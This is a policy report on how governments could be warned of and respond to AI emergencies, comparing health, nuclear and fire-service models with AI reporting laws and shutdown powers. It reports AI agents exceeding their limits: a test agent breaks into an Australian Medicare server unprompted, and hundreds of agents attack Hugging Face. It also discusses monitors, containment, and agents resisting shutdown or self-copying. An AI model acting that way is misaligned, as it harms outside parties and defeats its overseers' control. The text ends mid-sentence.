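The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, bind almost every country. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials answer four questions:

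1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The country has 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so the two steps together should take no more than three days. Each country also keeps a national contact point that WHO can reach at any hour.

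In the AI-assisted outbreak described earlier, eight people at two hospitals had pneumonia. If they were gravely ill and doctors could not identify the virus, officials could answer yes to the first two questions and would have to notify WHO. They would not need to know how far the virus would spread or that a chatbot was involved, because the regulations cover unusual events whatever their origin. Eight cases would fall far below SB 53's threshold.

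WHO's Director-General then decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. An emergency committee of outside experts advises, but the Director-General can declare an emergency without its agreement, as happened with mpox in July 2022, when the members were divided. A declaration allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations, which governments do not have to follow and which lapse after three months unless WHO extends them.

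COVID-19 exposed weaknesses at several steps. WHO learned of the cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website, not from a formal notification. Its emergency committee split when it met on 22 and 23 January, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. Many governments then did little until March.

The 2024 amendments, in force since September 2025, added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It applies when a communicable disease is spreading widely among and within several countries, is overwhelming their health systems, is causing substantial social or economic disruption and requires a coordinated international response. For the first three conditions, a high risk is enough. The new term may get the attention of ministers who ignored the old one, but the declaration would normally come later in an outbreak. Negotiators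 also considered a lower level, an "early action alert", but dropped it. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

### Four classes of emergency at a nuclear plant

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m., but plant staff did not declare an emergency until almost 7. Under the rules that followed, American nuclear plants sort emergencies into four classes, each of which triggers specific actions outside the plant.

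| Class | Condition of the plant | Action outside the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have declined, but nobody expects a release that needs an outside response | The plant informs state and local officials |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may have, and any release should be far below the limits for protecting the public | Officials put staff on standby and may open emergency centres |
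| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will, but doses above the limits should not extend past the site boundary | Officials staff the centres, send out monitoring teams and may tell residents to listen for instructions |
| General emergency | The core is badly damaged or soon will be, and doses above the limits may reach people outside | The plant recommends evacuation or shelter, and officials decide |

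The limits come from federal guidance, which recommends evacuation or shelter when people might otherwise receive 10 to 50 millisieverts over four days.

Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, which are instrument readings or events that put it in a particular emergency class, so operators do not have to judge the severity from scratch. One set is based on the state of the three barriers between the fuel and the outside world: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. Losing or nearly losing the cladding or the cooling system means an alert. Losing or nearly losing any two barriers means a site area emergency. If two are lost and the third is lost or nearly lost, the plant declares a general emergency.

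A plant must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of signs of one becoming available to its operators, and to notify state and local authorities within another 15. It must also tell the federal regulator within an hour. Once officials decide to warn residents within about ten miles, sirens and other alerts should reach them in roughly 15 minutes.

AI companies could count failed barriers, as nuclear plants do. An agent under test usually has limits on what it may access, an isolated computing environment and monitors that let staff stop it. A rule could require the company to call the regulator if one barrier failed. If all three failed, the regulator could ask cloud companies to cut the agent off. This would work less well than at a nuclear plant, because a reactor stays where it is and engineers have a fair idea of how a melting core behaves. Counting barriers would also miss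 cases where a model helps someone grow a pathogen while all three barriers hold.

### The duty to tell other countries

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on the morning of the 28th, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later.

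The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. The country where the accident happens must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, exact location and nature of the accident, then continue to send information such as the likely cause, the weather and the protective measures planned. Every member must have a contact point available around the clock.

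The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and the country where the accident happens decides whether a release could matter abroad. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts were too small to harm people in the rest of Europe, so the convention may not have required a report. Other countries still knew about the release because they could detect it with their own instruments. By contrast, an AI agent's actions leave their clearest traces in the developer's own logs, which foreign governments cannot read.

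### The deadlines for AI companies

Four sets of rules now cover frontier developers or the makers of high-risk AI systems, an EU legal category that includes systems used in hiring, policing and medical devices.

| Rule | Starting event | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES, or an appropriate authority such as the police for 24-hour reports | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
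| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer learns of an incident, or of facts that make one reasonable to believe | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | None in the code, but the AI Act allows fines of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
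| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system becomes aware of a serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Set by national law, or the same €15 million or 3 per cent where the AI Office supervises |

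The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets out how its signatories can comply. They can send an incomplete first report, then update it at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

Other sectors have tighter deadlines. The EU's rules for banks and insurers, known as DORA, require a firm to report a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The second limit stops a firm from gaining time by delaying classification. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report the more serious incidents and operators of critical infrastructure one hour.

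Developers may have good reason to want more time to report, since it can be hard to establish what an agent did and why. But 15 days is a long time to wait for a report when the agent is still running, and California's 24-hour limit applies only if the developer has already recognised a risk to life.

### Did the EU postpone Article 73?

Before the summer of 2026, the European Commission and law firms such as Latham & Watkins told companies to expect Article 73 to apply from August. In July the EU passed a law known as the Omnibus, which delayed many duties for high-risk systems. Whether it delayed Article 73 depends on how three provisions interact.

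Article 73 of the AI Act formally began to apply with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and no amendment changes its date.

However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed sections. Those sections start to apply on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Omnibus, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Article 73 is in force, but it seems to cover no systems before December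 2027. This is an inference from the text, and a court could read it differently.

The final guidance is also late. The Commission consulted on a draft the previous autumn but still had not published the final version in July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident. They cite German petrol stations, whose pricing programs reacted to each other and pushed prices up without any agreement between the companies. A provider that checked only its own program would find no malfunction to report.

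The duties on general-purpose models matter more for frontier developers, and the National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus did not change them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but that it may not cover future incidents. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

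### Eighty-four days in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent researched public spending on medicines. The agent used an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server, and it read non-public files and created a small test file.

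The harm was slight. The files contained aggregate statistics and program settings, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the information was "not sitting behind a particularly high fence", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). He was concerned that the agent had bypassed this protection without being asked to.

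| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and report it to the national cybersecurity centre | 88 |
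| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the government counts 84 days between the break-in and the email. That count starts from 18 June, the date in California at the time of the breach, when it was already 19 June in Australia. Measured in Australian time, the gap was just under 83 days.

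OpenAI emailed a mailbox where members of the public can report security flaws. Albanese called this unacceptable. An outside researcher who found a flaw would have used the same address, but OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent and could have telephoned. The agency is also partly to blame, because staff checked the mailbox once a day and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. A contact point of the kind the health regulations require would have cut most of that delay.

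OpenAI needed the four weeks between discovery and notification for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a poor reason to withhold a first warning, though it would reasonably explain a late final report. Services Australia could have closed the portal while OpenAI was still investigating. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", with a first public notice "as soon as possible".

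### What each clock would have changed

The table below applies the AI deadlines to the Medicare breach as if each rule had covered it and OpenAI had first learned of the breach on 12 August.

| Rule | Report due | Days after the breach | Did the rule cover the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 57 | No, it was not yet in force |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 59 | Arguable, since the model was internal, the portal was outside the EU and the harm was small |
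| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 69 | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI |
| Article 73, 15 days | 27 August | 69 | No, a research agent is not a high-risk system |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | 83 | |

Even a report made immediately on discovery, on 12 August, would have come 54 days after the break-in, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened the 83 days by at most 29. The reports would have gone to authorities in Sacramento, New York or Brussels. None of these rules requires a developer to tell a foreign government that the developer's agent has entered that government's server.

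A shorter deadline could make detection worse. If a company must report an incident within 72 hours of finding it, it may prefer not to look very hard. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to review what it described as billions of agent runs, and a company that had skipped that review would have had nothing to report.

The nuclear rules deal with this by starting the 15 minutes when the signs become available to the operators, whether or not anyone notices them. Similarly, American health privacy rules count a data breach as discovered on the first day an organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. OpenAI had records of the run in June. If the law had given the company, say, seven days to check the logs of agents with internet access and three more to report, Services Australia would have heard by 29 June.

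Such a rule would need to define a reasonable check that smaller developers could afford. Better detection by the targets themselves would also help. The Australian inquiry is examining how the country's security agencies missed the break-in until OpenAI told them.

### Testing the criteria on real incidents

A deadline is useful only if the law's definition of an incident covers the right events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention, and applied them to ten incidents. A rater works through these questions:

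1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the rater?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
5. Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm?
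6. Does containing it require more than one country?
7. Is there permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

A yes to the third question is enough to escalate an incident before any harm has appeared. The idea comes from the health regulations' list of diseases that governments must always report. Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that justify escalating this early: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the harm. For example, if a chatbot gives someone instructions for a weapon, the developer may know about the conversation but never learn what the person did next.

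SB 53 mostly requires developers to report an incident only after it has caused harm, so a thief may have had stolen weights for months before the developer has to report the theft. The EU code is better here because it lists the theft itself as a cybersecurity breach.

The framework escalated five of the ten incidents, assigned two the lower grade of alert and discarded three. It worked best on distinct events with an obvious AI cause, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. It worked less well on harms that build up. For example, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, but no single image would reach the threshold for severe harm. Gomez and colleagues therefore group related incidents, as DORA does for failures at banks that share a cause.

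Their scoring of these cases is not entirely consistent. They say the deepfakes passed the severity test once grouped, but also that the case never reached the required level in any single category of harm. A rater who applied the written scale strictly would not have escalated it. They fairly take this as evidence that severity scales handle psychological harm and loss of dignity badly, but it also means the result depended partly on judgement.

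Some harms are ongoing rather than separate incidents. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms as banks treat fraud. Banks accept a normal level of losses and raise the alarm when losses rise above it. AI companies would first have to agree on what to count, because they currently use different definitions.

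The framework may require evidence of AI's role too early. It excluded an alleged plot in India to make the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. It would be safer to pass on the report of a suspected weapon while someone checks the suspect's computer for AI use.

How the framework would treat the Medicare breach depends on the meaning of "loss of control". If the term covers an agent that breaks into a foreign server without being told to, the framework would require immediate escalation. Otherwise, the breach would probably count as a near miss and require an alert.

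### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange no later than November.

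In RAND's exercises, participants could not tell whether China or a rogue agent had attacked Los Angeles. Through such a channel, a Chinese official could say "we are seeing the same thing," which might prevent a military response.

But governments that have a channel must also agree on what to report through it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems. A similar list for AI might begin with an agent that its developer cannot stop and that has spread to computers in the other country. Neither government will want to reveal what its own models can do, and each may suspect that what the other reports as a runaway agent is deliberate espionage. A channel also works only if the other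 side answers. In February 2023, after an American jet had shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call.

### False alarms and what to tell the public

If warnings are easier to raise, more of them will be wrong. Suppose a developer's monitor screens a billion agent runs, of which 100 include a break-in. The monitor catches 99 per cent of the break-ins and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other runs. It will produce 99 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all will take nearly 17,000 hours. A second automatic check can reduce the number of flags people must check, but it will also discard some real cases. This workload makes OpenAI's slow review easier to understand, but it doesn't account for the four weeks that passed after OpenAI had found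 the breach.

Frequent false alarms can make people ignore real ones. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. This is a good reason to be cautious with sirens, but a report to a regulator interrupts only a duty officer. Nuclear plants report unusual events fairly often, and hardly anyone outside the industry notices. So the threshold for telling an authority can be low, and far below the threshold for alerting the public.

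On 13 January 2018, an official in Hawaii mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming ballistic missile to mobile phones across the state. The authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones, partly because they had no cancellation message ready. An agency that might one day announce an AI emergency could write its correction in advance.

A public alert also has to tell people what to do. If someone has interfered with a water treatment plant, people at home need to know not to drink the tap water, whether or not an AI agent was responsible. Hearing only that an AI agent has escaped gives them nothing to act on. In most AI emergencies, the water company, bank or health department should therefore issue the alert in its usual form. An AI authority might speak directly to the public when the instruction concerns the AI itself, for example to disconnect an agent from email and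 bank accounts.

### Why companies and governments stay silent

Giving a warning can harm whoever gives it. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations discourage restrictions that go beyond the risk, but governments imposed them anyway. Officials who remember this may delay their own warnings to wait for another test result.

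AI developers that report an incident can lose customers, face lawsuits and invite stricter laws. Gomez and colleagues add that developers usually have the only early view of a dangerous event and the least reason to report it. That supports a legal duty to report, but the fine for breaking it has to be large enough to matter. Suppose news of an incident would cost a company $50 million in lost contracts, whether the company announced it or someone else found out. With a fine of $1 million, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of being found out is above 98 per cent. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, and a chance of 8 per cent would be enough.

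Protection for those who report can work alongside fines. American aviation regulators normally waive the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential scheme within ten days. International rules on air accidents require investigators to look for causes without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that makes companies report near misses, which is where protection would probably bring in the most information. A company could use such protection to escape punishment for recklessness, so the aviation scheme excludes crimes and deliberate violations.

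It also helps if governments and companies cannot easily hide a danger. WHO can act on unofficial reports and ask a government to respond within 24 hours. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers and lets members of the public file reports. Cloud companies and the owners of attacked systems may also have evidence.

Australia's reaction to the Medicare breach could discourage the next company from reporting one. OpenAI came forward about a break-in that nobody else had noticed, and the government responded by asking whether OpenAI had committed a crime. But Albanese had good reason to be angry about OpenAI's delay. The AI safety law that Australia plans for 2027 could set a heavy penalty for a late report and a lighter one, or none, for an accident that the developer reports within a few days.

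## Responding: who takes charge and what they may order

Once a warning arrives, somebody has to take charge, and that person needs to know which orders other people must obey. Half a century ago, fire services found a good way to decide who takes charge, and some countries have sensible laws on what that person may order. Both are harder with AI, because the people who know how to stop a model mostly work for the company that built it, and few governments can yet compel that company to act.

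### How fire crews share one command

In autumn 1970, wildfires in southern California burned more than half a million acres and killed 16 people in 13 days. Crews from many departments came to help but got in each other's way. Their radios did not work together, they had different names for the same equipment, and some supervisors had far more people under them than they could direct. Congress paid for a joint programme to fix these problems, through which Californian and federal fire agencies developed the Incident Command System (ICS). American emergency services now use it for emergencies ranging from road accidents to hurricanes.

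Under the Incident Command System (ICS), one incident commander sets the objectives and is responsible for the result. The first qualified responder on the scene takes command, however junior, and briefs a more senior officer before handing over. Everyone else has exactly one supervisor. The commander handles operations, planning, logistics and finance alone on a small incident, but appoints a chief for each on a large one.

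A supervisor's span of control, the number of people they direct, is normally between three and seven, with five as the target. A commander with five subordinates who each direct five more can run a team of 31, and another layer brings the total to 156, with nobody directing more than five people. ICS also standardizes terms, so a commander who asks for a strike team of fire engines gets five engines of the same type with one leader and a shared radio channel, whichever departments they come from.

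If several agencies have legal responsibility for the same incident, they form a unified command, agree on one set of objectives and give them to a single operations chief. A unified command can also include staff from a private company, as it did in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The US Coast Guard had the legal authority, but only BP and other oil companies had the equipment and engineers to close a well about a mile under the sea. BP staff therefore worked inside the command, and a Coast Guard officer made the final decisions. It took 87 days to stop the oil, and many Americans suspected that BP was really in charge.

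An AI emergency could look much the same. The developer would have the logs and the engineers, but it would also fear lawsuits, so it should advise the incident commander rather than take command. Disaster sociologists point out that ICS works best among people who have trained together, and most AI engineers have probably never met a county emergency manager. An incident commander also could not compel them to do anything without a law authorizing the order.

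### Emergency powers that run out after 30 days

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a useful model for such a law. It lets ministers make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that take effect before Parliament votes on them. The regulations can requisition property, ban travel or give an official new powers of command. Ministers may make them only if they meet four conditions:

- an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen
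- new rules are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it
- the need is urgent
- existing law might be too slow or too weak

Each rule must also be proportionate to the part of the emergency it deals with. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, ban strikes or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers can then make new ones, but must meet all the conditions again.

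Suppose an agent running in a British data centre is draining bank accounts across the country. The Act counts disruption to the supply of money as damage to human welfare, so a large enough theft could be an emergency. An order to cut off the customer who rents the machines the agent runs on would probably pass the tests of necessity and proportion. Switching off the whole data centre might not, because hospitals may use the same building and cutting off one account could be enough.

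If the agent is running in Virginia, British regulations will not apply to it. Ministers are also reluctant to use these powers. Although the COVID-19 pandemic was plainly an emergency, they relied on public health law and a new act of Parliament instead.

### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission has the clearest legal power of any Western authority over general-purpose models, and has been able to use it since August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw the model or recall it. A developer that refuses risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious incident.

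Going by the Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawal means stopping further supply, while recall means getting the product back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could disable it within minutes.

The Commission can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It must first evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated cause for concern. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission an alert. Before making a formal request, officials may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and turn its promises into binding commitments. They must give the developer at least ten working days to put its case, unless the matter is too urgent.

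This procedure suits a released model whose safeguards turn out to be weak, but it is much less suited to an escaped agent. A company testing a model internally has not put it on the market, so the Commission would have nothing to withdraw. The Act also puts nobody in command of the banks, hospitals and police that would deal with the damage.

### The shutdown power California is considering

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a study of emergency shutoffs for AI, reviving an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The state's Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in mid-November, after consulting the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and four outside experts.

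The agency recommends letting state officials halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect before any court hearing, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed.

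These safeguards resemble the British tests of necessity and proportion. Legislators could also add the British time limit, which would require officials to justify a shutdown again after 30 days. Without a deadline, an official who fears blame for the next incident has little reason to decide that the danger has passed.

The developer would have to try to contain the problem first. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state's power would apply if a company refused to act. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, says it would also apply if a developer were unable to contain the danger. A fine may persuade a company that refuses, but if the company has tried and failed, the state needs help from someone else, such as the cloud provider whose machines the agent is using.

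The report partly addresses this. According to *Al Bayan*, an Emirati newspaper, developers would have to work out containment plans with their cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent organisations would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These tests might do more good than the shutdown power, because they could reveal a faulty shutdown mechanism before anyone needed it.

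None of this is law. All bills from California's previous legislative session died when it ended on 30 November, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). The new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December, then break until 4 January, the day Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office.

Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted AI safety bills and that he would issue an executive order the following week so state agencies could start preparing (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026). Such an order can prepare staff, but the shutdown power itself needs a vote. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Courts might still strike down the rules, which Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, considers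 a bigger risk than Congress overriding them.

### The proposals in Congress

A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

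A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it would have a strong financial reason to obey. But a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day. If the order stopped all its sales, paying the penalty could cost less than complying, at least until a court stepped in.

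The bill also may not cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, is a newer proposal. Its three sponsors, from both parties, released an outline on 19 November and were still writing the text. The act would include "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

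A Republican president could veto either proposal, even though Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory kill switches but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). For now, the House has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Its members can use their contacts to find out what happened and advise Congress, but the caucus cannot give orders to developers.

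| Authority | What it could order | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | In force |
| UK ministers | Any necessary and proportionate measure within the UK, for up to 30 days | In force |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | A provider to suspend a service | In force |
| State of California | A developer to halt a model that it cannot or will not contain | Recommendation to the legislature |
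| US Department of Homeland Security | A large developer to slow down or stop a system | Bill in a House committee |
| US federal government under the SAFE AI Act | A developer to stop a dangerous model | Outline only |

### No agreed point at which an emergency begins

Officials with emergency powers also need to know when to use them. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by RAND in July 2025, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety policies took different approaches to escalation, and specialists disagreed about which model abilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs to watch for.

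The first signs of an escaped agent may be scattered among organisations that each have a harmless explanation. The developer sees odd behaviour in a test and suspects a bug, the cloud company sees a customer using a lot of computing power, and a victim sees an ordinary break-in. If each waits for another to declare an emergency, nobody takes command, a problem fire chiefs rarely have because anyone can see the smoke.

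Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and they want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also recommend that governments track computing resources. Such tracking would have helped the participants in RAND's later robot exercises, who could not tell which machines to shut down.

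American agencies have since agreed on what a control incident is, but the term is too broad to serve as the threshold for mobilising a government. It includes an agent making one unauthorised payment, which no government should mobilise for. California's proposed test of an imminent catastrophe is too strict for this purpose. It may be right for a compulsory shutdown, but officials need to start working together well before they have compelling evidence of a catastrophe.

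A government could use a few observable events to trigger intermediate steps in its response. For example, if an AI agent acted on computers outside its developer's systems, the developer would have to join a call with the national cyber agency. If the developer could not confirm within two hours that it had stopped every copy, the agency would appoint an incident commander. The commander could ask for compulsory powers if the copies were still spreading or the developer refused to help. The two-hour limit is only an illustration, and a real one should be based on how long developers take in drills.

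Such a scale would not require specialists to agree on why agents escape or which test scores are alarming. Like a count of failed safety barriers, it would miss most cases where a model helps a person do harm. It also depends on the developer noticing that an agent has escaped, which took more than a week in July 2026.

### Nine days in July

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), except the last, which follows from Broadband Breakfast's account.

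| July 2026 | What happened | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test attack Hugging Face | OpenAI for the agents, Hugging Face for its own systems, nobody for both |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Hugging Face, which can secure its systems but has no control over the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | OpenAI for containment, Hugging Face for its own repairs |
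| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Still the two companies, each for its own part |

So the company that ran the agents, which could have stopped them, did not recognise them as the attackers until nine days after the attack began. During those nine days, the organisation with the most reason to act had no way to stop them.

A power to order a shutdown would have made little difference. Before 20 July, officials would not have known which developer to give the order to. After that, OpenAI was already acting, so it probably would not have met the condition in California's proposal that the developer cannot or will not contain the danger.

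A liaison officer, the ICS role that deals with organisations outside the command, would have been more useful. On 16 July the officer could have telephoned every company known to run large tests of AI agents and asked each to check its logs for contact with Hugging Face. That might have saved up to four days. It would not have reduced the damage from this attack, which was already over, but in a future attack the agents may still be active when the victim reports it.

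Large groups of agents are also harder to supervise. METR's independent investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If one person can supervise five agents, as with firefighters, watching 700 would take 140 people, more than any developer will assign to a test. A developer therefore needs a control that stops the whole test at once, and automatic monitoring that can trigger it.

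### What it costs to stop too much

In May 2021 criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company did not know whether the criminals could also reach the pipeline's controls, so it shut the entire line down for about five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and petrol stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel.

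The company's caution was understandable, but a lack of information led to a bigger shutdown. Japan's AI Safety Institute expects the same problem with AI in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026). It sorts systems by whether staff can observe what the AI is doing and whether they can control it. Staff who can observe a system but not control it may see a failure spread and be unable to intervene. The institute recommends improving both abilities, for example with logs that show which data and outside services an agent has used, and controls that isolate one part of a system.

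It also proposes "AI as an Incident Judge", a system that would infer the cause of an incident and decide how much to shut down. This could be useful when an agent acts faster than people can. But if the judge is built on the same model as the failing agent, it may have the same fault, and an operator who cannot tell why the agent acted may also be unable to tell why the judge cleared it. The decision to stop a hospital's systems should stay with a person who can phone the hospital.

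A simple calculation shows why narrow orders are so useful. Suppose an escaped agent could cause $10 billion of damage, and that a shutdown would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. Switching off a popular model for everyone would cost its users $200 million. The shutdown is worth the cost if

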